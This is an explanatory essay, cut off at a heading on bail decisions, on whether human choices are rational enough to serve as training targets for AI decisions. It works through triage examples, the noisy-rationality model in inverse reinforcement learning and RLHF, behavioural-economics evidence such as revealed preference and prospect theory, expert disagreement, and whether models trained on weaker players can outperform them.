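# Is human behaviour rational enough to be the ground truth for training AI decisions?

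## What does it mean to treat human behaviour as ground truth?

In machine learning, ground truth means the answers that developers train a system to reproduce or score it against. Sometimes those answers can be checked independently, as when a biopsy shows whether a scan was right about a tumour. Decisions about what to do can rarely be checked this way, so developers record what people did, or ask them which of two results is better, and train the system on that. This only makes sense if what people do is linked to what is right or wanted. Developers usually make that link by assuming that people choose rationally, apart from random error.

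Triage, deciding which casualties to treat first, shows how much depends on that assumption. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) presents a language model with a case in which a car has hit a thief and a person who was trying to stop the thief. The thief has the more serious injuries, and the medic must decide whom to treat first. Suppose the medic chooses the other person.

### What one choice shows

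From this and enough similar cases, a system could learn to predict what medics do, for example that they will pass over the thief seven times in ten. That forecast would not show whether the medics were right to do so. *Preferences as fairness judgments*, a review of how economists elicit preferences, compares value functions fitted to predict choices to a physical formula for the path of a falling leaf. A company can use such a function to predict which features of a fitness app will attract buyers, without caring whether the buyers choose well.

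A system could also try to learn what the medic wants. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* points out that we infer preferences from choices because we can't observe them directly. The preference may not even have existed until the moment of choice. Several different wants could also explain the medic's choice. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues call a tendency to rank patients by their moral responsibility for the situation "merit focus", and a tendency to rank them by closeness to the medic's own unit "affiliation focus". If the person who chased the thief was a fellow soldier, either tendency would lead to the same choice. A medic who wanted to treat the worst injuries first, but misjudged which were worst, could also make that choice.

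This ambiguity is common in the data researchers use. In one scenario from *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024), the only ambulance medic in a rural area is loading a patient when they learn that the patient is an armed robber and that the shop clerk he shot is inside, in equally serious condition. The ambulance can carry only one of them. The paper labels driving off with the robber as high "continuing care", a tendency to stay with current patients. But a medic might well make the same choice because they refuse to rank patients by past conduct, which is part of the paper's definition of fairness. When Hu and colleagues prompted a Llama 2 model to value continuing care, its written explanation included both reasons.

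What people do can also differ from what they ought to do. For wounded soldiers, Article 12 of *Geneva Convention (I)* allows only "urgent medical reasons" to decide the order of treatment. A military medic who passes over a worse-injured enemy has broken that rule, even if the medic sincerely wanted to and many colleagues would have done the same. The rule doesn't decide who should be treated first when the injuries are equal, and experts disagree about those cases. *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) announced a research programme on such decisions by DARPA, the US defence research agency. It quotes the programme's manager, Matt Turek, as saying that this disagreement is a difficulty because conventional evaluation "implicitly requires human agreement to create ground-truth data". The British defence laboratory Dstl ran a related trial with medics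 in October 2025. Its *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes scenarios with no "correct" answer, such as whether to treat an injured attacker or the victim first.

"Human behaviour as ground truth" can mean what people do, what they want, or what they ought to do, and the medic's choice is direct evidence only of what the medic did. To infer what the medic wants, a learner needs a premise about how wants produce choices, and to infer what the medic ought to do, it also needs a moral or professional standard. According to *Debiasing or regularisation*, the consensus before behavioural economics took off in the 1980s and 1990s was that people's preferences are complete, consistent, independent of context and revealed in choice, so economists could infer people's welfare from their behaviour. Behavioural research then found systematic patterns in choice that violate consistency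 and have no plausible bearing on welfare. The training methods below rely to varying degrees on something close to the older view, with an allowance for error.

### Three training routes

Imitation learning is the most direct way to treat human behaviour as ground truth. Developers collect demonstrations, which are records of human decisions or series of actions and the situations in which people made them. They then adjust the system until it gives a high probability to the action the person took. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the action to take in each situation or the probability of taking it. The medics also have a policy, even if they couldn't write it down. If they pass over the thief seven times in ten, a well-fitted imitator does so with probability 0.7. Instruction tuning is a version of this for language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert,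 2025) describes it as training the model to predict the next token, a short piece of text, in contexts close to the examples it has seen. Imitation learning doesn't take into account what the person was trying to achieve, so a system can copy the medics accurately even if they are irrational, but the copy is only good if their decisions were right.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the goals behind people's behaviour. It represents those goals as a reward function, which assigns each situation or action a number for how much someone wants it. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting with a reward function and searching for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. For triage, developers might list features of each casualty, such as severity of injury, blame for the incident and time already spent on treatment, and have an algorithm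 find weights that give the observed choices a high reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) sets up the problem this way, using driving as an example of a task where people trade off many aims and would struggle to specify how much each one counts. IRL is attractive because the weights carry over to situations that nobody demonstrated. A system with the right weights might even serve the medic's goals better than the medic does.

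The backward step needs a human model, an assumption about how a person's goals produce that person's behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, treat it as a function *f* from reward functions to policies. The learner observes a policy and looks for a reward function that *f* maps to that policy. With a different *f*, the same behaviour can yield a different reward function. If medics pass over the thief, a learner that assumes they are infallible will conclude that blame outweighs severity, while one that expects them to miss internal bleeding will conclude much less. Skalse and Abate list three standard human models (perfect optimality, noisy rationality and causal entropy maximisation), all of which assume that a person chooses optimally up to some noise. Real people differ from all three, a mismatch that researchers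 call misspecification.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge instead of acting. As Lambert describes it, developers start with a language model that can follow a user's questions. They collect people's preferences between outputs and use them to fit a reward model, a neural network that serves as the reward function. Then they train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A medic would read two triage plans and pick the better one instead of treating casualties. This method assumes that each pick reflects, with some slips, a reward function that the person has, and so also that the person can tell which plan is better. RLHF is now one part of post-training, the set of methods that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Developers also use rewards that they can verify, as in mathematics, but they can't verify an answer to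 the case of the thief in the same way.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats both IRL and RLHF as learning from choices that people make approximately in line with a reward function. In an RLHF comparison, the set of options is explicit because the person sees both, while in an IRL demonstration it is implicit and includes everything the person could have done. This makes demonstrations informative but risky, since the learner has to guess the set. If the medic never saw the thief lying behind the car, the medic's choice is not evidence of their attitude to thieves.

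### The noisy-rationality rule

The human model that both routes most often share is noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality. A person picks option *c* with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward *r*(*c*) times a number β:

P(*c*) = exp(β · *r*(*c*)) / [sum of exp(β · *r*(*c′*)) over all available options *c′*]

β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, whatever its reward. As β grows, the probability piles up on the best option.

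With only two options, A and B, the rule reads exp(β · *r*(A)) / [exp(β · *r*(A)) + exp(β · *r*(B))]. Dividing top and bottom by exp(β · *r*(A)) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

This is the logistic function of β times the reward difference. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives it as the standard form for RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives both forms under the older name, the Bradley–Terry model. Only the difference in reward matters, so adding ten points to both options does not change the probability.

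Suppose A is the better option. The rule then gives these chances that the person picks it:

| β | A better by 0.1 | A better by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52% | 73% |
| 3 | 57% | 95% |
| 10 | 73% | over 99.9% |

Under this rule, people make most of their mistakes when the options differ little in reward. In the table, β = 10 with a difference of 0.1 gives the same 73% as β = 1 with a difference of 1. Choices reveal only the product of β and the reward difference, so nobody can estimate β from them without independent information about the rewards, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes. RLHF usually sets β to 1 and lets training determine the scale of the reward model's outputs.

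The rule developed across several fields. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that people choose options in proportion to their value, which becomes the rule above if the value is exp(β · *r*). Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) assumed optimal behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir used the exponential form in a Bayesian version of IRL in 2007, and a year later Ziebart and colleagues derived an exponential rule for whole series of actions from the principle of maximum entropy. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues fitted neural reward models to human comparisons, and also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers will be wrong, so the model predicts a 5% error rate even when one option is overwhelmingly better. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) still builds on the exponential rule.

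The exponential rule has some justification beyond convenience. Jeon and colleagues derive it for a person who settles for good enough, and whose choices on average fall short of the best reward by some fixed amount. Among all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the exponential rule has the maximum entropy, which roughly means that it builds in no further assumptions. A larger shortfall gives a smaller β. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites another argument, in which the rule is the best policy for someone who starts out indifferent and has limited energy for finding out which action brings the most reward. Both are good reasons to use the rule when one knows nothing about a person's errors except their size, but they don't support using it when the errors have a known direction.

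### Noise and systematic bias

Noise is error with no consistent direction, so it tends to cancel over many decisions, whereas systematic bias pushes the same way each time. Suppose that, by the medics' own values, treating casualty A first is worth one unit of reward more than treating casualty B first. The medics are tired and rushed, and β is 1, so about 73 in 100 correctly treat A first. If β is known, a learner can recover the true difference from the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.73/0.27), which is almost exactly 1, even though the medics were wrong more than a quarter of the time. With 100 decisions, the observed share typically differs from 73% by about four percentage points, and with 10,000 by less than half a point.

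Errors can also be systematic. Horter and colleagues describe a doctor who anchors on an early diagnosis of asthma and discounts later signs of heart failure. If casualty A is that patient, and the word "asthma" on the chart leads 73 medics in 100 to treat B first, the same calculation gives ln(0.27/0.73), or about −1. The learner infers that the medics care less about A than about B, by a full unit, and 10,000 such decisions strengthen that inference. Assuming that the medics are more error-prone makes the inferred difference larger, at about −2 when β = 0.5. For any positive β, the rule assumes that people are more likely to choose the better option, so the learner interprets a steady majority for the worse option as a preference for it.

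Many biases are milder than this, and make people less likely to choose the better option without making them favour the worse one. That is presumably why *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that a fitted β approximates many known biases well enough to improve what the learner infers. It also found that setting β too high is especially harmful. *Human irrationality* (2021) instead models each bias separately, using simulated people, including one who judges an outcome's likelihood partly by how good it would be and another who favours immediate reward. But this approach requires knowing which bias to model. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if noisy rationality cannot explain what people do even when the researcher knows their reward function, a learner that relies on it cannot infer the correct reward function from behaviour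 alone.

Calling a choice biased also requires a standard to compare it with. A medic who treats members of the home unit before an enemy with worse injuries is biased by the standard of the Geneva Convention, but the choice may accurately reflect what the medic wants. Horter and colleagues use as their standard the preference a person would express without the distorting influence, and they acknowledge that they are assuming such a preference exists. That assumption seems fair for the asthma chart, since few doctors would defend the mistake once they saw it. It is much weaker for the thief and the bystander, because a medic might still treat the bystander first after thinking it over for a week.

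How well all three training routes work depends on which kind of error dominates. An imitator that always takes the medics' most common choice would be right every time in the tired-medic example and wrong every time in the asthma one. IRL would recover the medics' values in the tired-medic example but reverse them in the asthma one. In RLHF, the reward model would learn the reversed ranking, and the next stage of training would search for the outputs that score highest on it.

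## How far do people depart from rational choice, and can it be measured?

To measure how often people choose badly, and in which direction, researchers need a standard of good choice. One standard is consistency, or whether a person's choices fit together. Another is success, or whether the choices get the person what they want. A medic who always treats the loudest casualty first is consistent, but this is a poor rule for saving lives because casualties who are close to death are often quiet. Economists have a precise test for consistency that doesn't require knowing what people want.

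### The revealed-preference test

Suppose a person has $10 a day to spend on apples and pears. On Monday, apples cost $1 each and pears cost $2, and the person spends all $10 on 2 apples and 4 pears. On Tuesday, the prices swap, and the person spends all $10 on 4 apples and 2 pears. Tuesday's basket would have cost only $8 on Monday, which suggests that the person prefers Monday's basket. But Monday's basket would also have cost only $8 on Tuesday, which suggests the opposite. If the person's tastes stayed the same and more fruit is better, no ranking of the baskets fits both choices. Buying each basket on the other day would have given the person the same fruit for $16 instead of $20.

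The general version of this test is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. A person reveals a preference for basket A over basket B by choosing A when B cost no more. The test also applies to chains of these preferences. If the person reveals a preference for A over B and for B over C, they must never buy C when A was strictly cheaper. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices passes exactly when the choices maximise some utility function for which more is always better. A utility function does the same job here as a reward function, so if someone fails the test, a learner that assumes perfect optimality cannot find a reward function of this kind that explains every choice.

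Many people fail somewhere in a long test, so Afriat also proposed an efficiency index that measures how badly. Researchers multiply every budget by the same number *e* when they work out what the person could have afforded, and look for the largest *e*, up to 1, at which the contradictions disappear. If *p* stands for the prices at which the person bought basket *x*, that purchase reveals a preference for *x* over another basket *y* only if

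*e* · (cost of *x* at prices *p*) ≥ (cost of *y* at prices *p*)

In the fruit example, *e* = 0.9 leaves the person with 9 to spend, but the other basket costs only 8, so the conflict remains. At *e* = 0.8 the other basket costs exactly what the person has, and the choices no longer reveal a strict preference either way. The index is therefore 0.8, the same as the ratio of 16 to 20.

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran this test online with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided a budget between two accounts, at prices that varied from round to round. Each account was equally likely to be the one that counted, so splitting points between them reduced the risk. The computer then picked one round at random and paid €0.25 a point. The average index was 0.881, so budgets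 had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a participant's contradictions. People with low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points below those with high incomes, less educated people 2.6 points below more educated people, women 2.4 points below men, and older people 5.1 points below the young. In an earlier experiment with 93 students and staff at Berkeley, the average was 0.954, even though that test had 50 rounds and was harder to pass. Experiments on students may therefore overstate how consistent people in general are.

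The scores also seem to reflect something outside the experiment. Households had 15–19% more wealth if the person in charge of their finances scored one standard deviation higher, after allowing for income, education and other characteristics. The link barely changed when Choi and colleagues added measures of risk attitude, conscientiousness and expected lifespan. But it is a correlation, and the main estimate comes from only 517 households.

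A person can score high and still choose badly. Someone who puts every point into the first account in every round scores a perfect 1, although in many rounds this means buying the more expensive account when the cheaper one is just as likely to pay out. To catch this, Choi and colleagues combined each participant's choices with a mirror image of them, in which the accounts were swapped, and tested the combined set. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. They also point out that people may handle a difficult problem by following a simple rule, which can make their choices consistent without revealing their true preferences. The medic who treats the loudest casualty would pass the test because he follows such a rule. So the test can catch errors that vary from one choice to the next, but it can miss an error that a person makes the same way every time, which is more dangerous for a learner.

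### The Allais choices and prospect theory

To find errors that lean one way, psychologists compare pairs of problems that a rational person should answer alike. The best-known pair goes back to the French economist Maurice Allais in 1953. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used a version of it in their 1979 paper on prospect theory. In the first problem, people choose between a certain 2,400 and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, they choose between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500. It helps to picture each option as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

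| | Tickets 1–33 | Ticket 34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First problem, safer | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| First problem, riskier | 2,500 | 0 | 2,400 |
| Second problem, safer | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Second problem, riskier | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |

In each problem, both options pay the same on tickets 35 to 100, so those tickets give no reason to prefer either. The two problems are identical on the first 34 tickets. Yet 82% of Kahneman and Tversky's participants took the safer option in the first problem, and only 17% did in the second.

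This breaks expected utility theory, which says that a rational person multiplies the utility *u* of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. With *u*(0) set to zero, preferring the certain 2,400 means

*u*(2,400) > 0.33 · *u*(2,500) + 0.66 · *u*(2,400), or 0.34 · *u*(2,400) > 0.33 · *u*(2,500)

Preferring the riskier option in the second problem means 0.33 · *u*(2,500) > 0.34 · *u*(2,400), which is the opposite inequality. No utility function satisfies both, however much the person dislikes risk. Random error doesn't explain the choices either. Under noisy rationality, for any given β, the chance of picking the safer option depends only on the difference in expected utility. That difference is 0.34 · *u*(2,400) − 0.33 · *u*(2,500) in both problems, so the rule predicts the same split in each.

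People disagree about whether the Allais choices are mistakes. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory, made them himself when Allais showed him a version of the problem, but decided he had been wrong after laying the options out as lottery tickets. Allais thought the choices were reasonable because certainty has a value of its own. When Paul Slovic and Tversky gave people the arguments for both sides in 1974, many still made the Allais choices. These choices don't violate GARP, the revealed-preference test, which, as Choi and colleagues stress, does not require expected utility. A learner that "corrects" them relies on Savage's view, which the choices themselves can't justify.

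Prospect theory is meant to describe such choices without judging them. Under the theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they have now, and losses count for more than gains of the same size. People also weight probabilities unevenly. An increase from 99% to 100% matters more to them than an increase from 33% to 34%, which produces the Allais pattern. They give tiny chances too much weight, which would help explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

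The original 1979 evidence came from small groups of students and university staff, with at most 141 answering any one question. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the 20 original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. The money was again hypothetical, and they scaled the sums to typical household incomes in each country. Everyone answered all the questions, in random order. With all countries pooled, the results replicated for 94% of the questions. The theory rests on 13 contrasts between questions, and 12 of those also replicated. When each question was tested separately in each country, 247 of 304 results (81%) were statistically significant in the original direction. Most of the effects (77%) were smaller than in 1979.

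The weakest results concerned the reflection effect, the tendency to avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. In 1979, 65% of participants preferred a 20% chance of winning 4,000 to a 25% chance of winning 3,000, but only 42% chose the 4,000 gamble when the same sums were losses. That is an odds ratio of 2.56, where 1 would mean no difference. In the replication, 51% chose the 4,000 gamble in both versions, and the odds ratio was about 1.03. This contrast replicated in only 3 of the 19 countries. Two other contrasts that test the reflection effect replicated in 12 and 16 countries, and the remaining ten replicated in all 19. Ruggeri and colleagues argue that people who are indifferent between two gains have no preference to reverse. That seems a fair reading of the 51%, but the evidence for the reflection effect is still weaker than the evidence for the Allais pattern.

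About 91% of the choices fitted prospect theory and about 44% fitted expected utility. This comparison favours prospect theory, because some version of it can accommodate any choice that expected utility allows. The biases are also less uniform than the averages suggest. In every problem a minority chose the other way, so a learner that applied the same correction to everyone would misread many of them. Still, the departures are systematic and appear in many countries. Choices over time are systematically biased too, with many people giving extra weight to immediate rewards (hyperbolic discounting).

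### How much experts disagree

Most people in these surveys were not professionals making decisions in their own field, but developers often take their ground truth from professionals. Researchers can measure how far professionals disagree by giving them the same cases and comparing their answers. Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this a noise audit in their 2021 book *Noise*, and criminal sentencing is one of their main examples. In 1974 researchers sent US federal judges reports on the same 20 offenders, largely drawn from real cases, and asked what sentences they would impose. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, differences of several years were common, and in one case the harshest sentence was more than 17 years longer than the mildest.

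An audit like this sets a minimum for the error even when nobody knows the right answer. If that offender had one right sentence, at least one judge missed it by more than eight and a half years. But the audit can't reveal a bias that all the judges share, because such a bias wouldn't change how much they disagree.

The disagreement was also partly predictable. A few judges were consistently harsher or more lenient than their colleagues. Some gave light sentences to drug traffickers and long ones to white-collar offenders, while others did the reverse. In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) interviewed 264 federal judges and gave each the same 16 hypothetical cases of bank robbery or fraud. They found widespread disagreement and traced it to patterns in each judge's outlook, including what the judge thought punishment was for. A judge who wants to deter other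 criminals and one who wants to rehabilitate the offender can both do exactly what they intend and still give very different sentences. The Federal Judicial Center, which published the 1974 audit, was more sceptical about this kind of explanation. It found that judges disagreed about how to treat some issues in the cases, but that these disagreements had no noticeable effect on the extent of disparity.

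The 1981 figures are rough. The judges had only seven facts about each case, and Clancy and colleagues accept that more information might reduce some of the disagreement. But they think they probably understated the total disparity, because they did not measure whether the same judge would give the same sentence twice. If they are right about the causes of the disparity, a learner that fits a single reward function to the judges' pooled decisions will treat differences of principle as slips. The judges will then appear careless, when many of them are consistent and simply disagree.

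### One person, many measures

A learner could avoid that mistake by measuring each person separately. Risk preference, or willingness to take risks, is a good test of whether this is possible, because psychologists and economists have many ways to measure it. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures to 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. Some were questions about attitudes, such as whether people see themselves as risk-takers, and others were questions about how often people smoked, gambled or took other risks. The rest were behavioural tasks, mostly with real money at stake, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that might burst.

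The measures agreed poorly. A correlation of 1 would mean that one measure predicts another perfectly, and 0 that it doesn't help at all. The average correlation between pairs of behavioural tasks was 0.08, so a person's score on one task accounted for less than 1% of the variation in scores on the other. The average correlation between the tasks and people's descriptions of their own attitudes was 0.06. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites 0.5 as the usual minimum for two measures meant to capture the same thing. Frey and colleagues also ranked the participants from most to least risk-taking on each task and averaged the ranks. The averages looked almost the same as if they had ranked people at random.

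Larger and newer data show slightly better agreement between measures. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 358 measures from long-running surveys with 579,114 respondents. The average correlation between measures was 0.17 overall and 0.20 among behavioural tasks. Reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random measurement error, was only 0.25 for the tasks, against 0.61 for people's descriptions of their attitudes. Although noisy measures would be expected to agree less, reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. Whether two measures covered the same area of life, and whether they were of the same type, mattered much more.

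Self-descriptions of risk preference are steadier than behavioural measures, which casts some doubt on the idea that choices reveal what people want better than words do. Economists have often preferred tasks with money at stake because people can say anything without consequences. Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor for risk preference from their data, mainly from self-descriptions. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that scores on this factor correlated at 0.85 with scores six months later, among the 109 people who came back for a retest. Steadiness alone doesn't make a self-description true, since someone can be wrong about themselves in the same way for years. The method can change the conclusions as well as the scores. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends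 on measurement*, found that people with better working memory and numeracy described themselves as slightly more tolerant of risk, but that behavioural tasks showed no such link on average.

Biases can replicate across 19 countries even when measures of individuals agree badly. If nearly everyone prefers the certain 2,400, the group has a strong bias, but researchers learn little about who is more cautious than whom. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that laboratory tasks may be so tightly structured that they override individual tendencies. So a researcher can predict with some confidence which way a group will lean in a familiar type of problem, but can be much less confident about inferring one person's attitude to risk from a handful of choices. This weakens one attraction of inverse reinforcement learning, which is that the weights it finds should carry over to situations nobody demonstrated.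 A weight for risk fitted to someone's lottery choices may be of very little use in predicting how the same person would treat risk to their health.

Measures of rationality also agree only weakly with one another. Among the Dutch participants, 624 had also taken part in a separate experiment, from which other researchers estimated how often each person chose at random instead of following their preferences. This estimate resembles the rationality parameter β. Choi and colleagues report that its correlation with their consistency index was only 0.18. The index had a correlation of 0.19 with scores on a three-question test of whether people stop to check an intuitive but wrong answer. People who scored higher on the index tended to be wealthier, and so did people who chose at random less often. Both measures therefore probably capture something real, but they don't identify the same people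 as rational, so a developer has no single number for a person's rationality to put into the model.

### Are biases a good use of limited thought?

So far the standard has been a person with unlimited time to think. In the 1950s the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that this is the wrong standard, because real people have limited information, time and ability to calculate. In his account, which he called bounded rationality, a sensible person often searches only until they find an option that is good enough. Someone selling a house, for example, takes the first offer above a certain price, because they could wait indefinitely for the best possible one.

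The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer went further and argued that simple rules can beat elaborate ones. His "take-the-best" rule compares two options using only the most informative clue that separates them. In tests on 20 real-world data sets in the 1990s, he and his colleagues found that it predicted new cases slightly better than multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues. A rule with less to estimate is less likely to fit accidents in the data. Whether a simple rule works depends on the environment. Many mass-casualty protocols begin by sending everyone who can walk to a separate area. This ignores most of what a medic could find out, but it works well when there are 50 casualties and most people who can walk are not about to die. It would work badly for a poisoning whose victims walk around for an hour before they collapse.

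Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned the idea into a method, resource-rational analysis, which they set out in 2020. They ask which mental procedure, out of those a brain can actually run, gives the best result after subtracting the cost of running it:

best procedure = the one that maximises (expected value of the resulting decision − expected cost of time and effort)

On this view, many biases are errors that remain because correcting them would take more thought than it is worth. Take anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting guess. Suppose a medic's first guess at how long a casualty can wait is 16 minutes too high, and each round of further thought halves the error but does as much harm as 3 minutes of error. The first round removes 8 minutes of error and the second removes 4, but a third would remove only 2. The medic should therefore stop after two rounds, with a guess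 that is still 4 minutes too high. If errors were twice as harmful, a third round would be worthwhile and the remaining error would fall to 2 minutes. In both cases the medic is still biased towards the first guess, but couldn't have done better by thinking for longer.

This reply is serious and affects how to interpret some of the evidence. The largest possible budget in the Dutch experiment was worth €25, so losing 12% of it would cost €3. Only one round in 25 paid out, so the expected loss was at most about 12 cents a round. It was reasonable not to think hard about that. The link with wealth suggests that some of the inconsistency carries over to more important decisions, but it can't show how much. The Allais choices are harder to explain as saved effort, because many people keep them after someone has explained the conflict.

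It does less to justify using behaviour as a guide to goals. The medic who stops 4 minutes short has used their time well, but the answer is still 4 minutes out, and the medic would prefer a more accurate one if it took no extra effort. A machine that can do the extra rounds of thought with almost no added time or effort has no reason to copy the error. Imitation would reproduce a compromise between accuracy and effort that only made sense given human limits.

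A learner could instead try to work backwards from the compromise to the goal. Resource rationality helps here because, unlike a fixed list of biases, it predicts how errors should change with the stakes. But the learner needs to know how hard the medic finds it to think. If each minute of error counts as a loss of 2 and each round of thought as a loss of 6, the medic stops at the same point as when the losses were 1 and 3. The learner can infer only the ratio between how much the medic cares and how hard the medic finds it to think, just as it can infer only the product of β and the reward difference from choices under noisy rationality. A tired medic who cares a great deal about accuracy can look the same as a rested one who cares less. A researcher with enough freedom to choose these losses could make almost any behaviour look like the best use of limited thought. To rule that out, the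 researcher has to measure the losses separately, for instance by varying the time available and seeing how the errors change.

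## Can a system trained on expert decisions do better than the experts?

Suppose 101 experts answer the same yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each expert is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Both results follow from the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, and both depend on the number of experts. With three experts instead of 101, the 98% falls to 65%. A system that learns the most common decision in a large set of records acts like the majority, so it avoids errors that individual experts make separately but repeats any error that most of them make.

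Experts who trained at the same schools and read the same charts are not independent, though. Suppose each expert has a 70% chance of being right in ordinary cases, which make up three-quarters of the total, and a 30% chance in the rest, which are misleading. Each expert is still right 60% of the time. But the majority now gets nearly all the ordinary cases right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it is right about 75% of the time, and adding a thousand more experts wouldn't improve on that. The patient with "asthma" on the chart is one of these misleading cases.

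### How an imitator takes a vote

An accurate imitator reproduces the experts' split instead of taking a majority vote. If 60% of them choose treatment A, it chooses A 60% of the time, which is no better than asking one expert at random. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that if all the experts are equally likely to handle any given case, a perfect imitator's average score equals the experts' average, so it can't beat the best of them.

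To get a vote, developers lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random a system's choices are. They raise the probability of each action to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

new P(*a*) = P(*a*)^(1/τ) / [sum of P(*a′*)^(1/τ) over all available actions *a′*]

At τ = 1 nothing changes. At τ = 0.5 the 60% becomes 69%, at τ = 0.1 it becomes 98%, and as τ approaches zero the system almost always takes the most common action. This is the noisy-rationality rule with 1/τ in place of β and the logarithm of an action's popularity in place of its reward, so lowering the temperature means treating popularity as a measure of quality.

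The most popular choice can be right even when most of the experts don't know the answer. Zhang and colleagues prove this for specialists who are right in their own area and choose at random elsewhere. Suppose ten doctors each know a different kind of case perfectly, and in every other case guess among four treatments. In any given case, one doctor knows the right treatment and about a quarter of the other nine pick it by luck, so it gets 32.5% of the choices. Each wrong treatment gets 22.5%. A model that imitates the doctors at low temperature, and so picks the most common choice, would be right every time, although each doctor is right only 32.5% of the time. But if the nine who don't know all favour the same wrong treatment, the model will pick that one.

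### Chess games by weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, where results show who plays better. They trained three transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on games from the website Lichess, whose records for January to October 2023 contain about a billion games. The first model learned only from players rated up to 1000, the second from players rated up to 1300 and the third from players rated up to 1500. The models received each game as text and had to predict what came next, without being given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program, and the researchers calculated the models' ratings from the results.

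At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above that of any player whose games they had learned from. They did this only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The third model, which learned from the strongest players, did not exceed its limit of 1500.

The researchers attribute this failure to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble one rated 2000 who makes random slips. If so, the errors that players rated 1500 still make come largely from things none of them understand, and a vote can't correct those errors. In positions that came up often, moves did vary less in the 1500 data than in the other two sets. This is suggestive, but the evidence comes from three models, and the players' strength changed along with the diversity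 of their moves. The measure of diversity also leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique.

Low temperature helped mainly by preventing blunders. It raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average for the model trained on the weakest players, and by much more in a few positions. That model chose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time, up from 23%, so it was still far from playing good chess. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

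In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated the experts to control their errors. They gave each simulated expert a set of beliefs about fictional people and places, generated paragraphs from those beliefs and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the paragraphs. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model completed over 80% of the facts correctly. Each question had many possible wrong answers and the false beliefs were independent, so few experts shared any one false belief and the truth was usually the most common belief. On yes-or-no questions, the majority of such experts would nearly always be wrong.

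Abreu and colleagues accept that real people often share their misconceptions, and they describe another way for a model to beat its sources. People may say more about subjects they know. With two experts, *a* and *b*, the model can beat both only if, on average over the test questions,

(*a*'s score − *b*'s score) × (*a*'s share of the data − *b*'s share of the data) > 0

In other words, whoever is better at a type of question must tend to supply more of the answers to it. That seems plausible for lawyers writing about law. It is a less safe assumption in a hospital, where cardiologists may decide most heart cases but inexperienced doctors may handle many of the emergencies at night. The paper also considers questions that no expert can answer alone, because one expert knows one of the facts needed and another knows the other. A model that learns how such facts fit together may be able to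 answer these questions, which a vote among the experts cannot do.

### Bail decisions in New York

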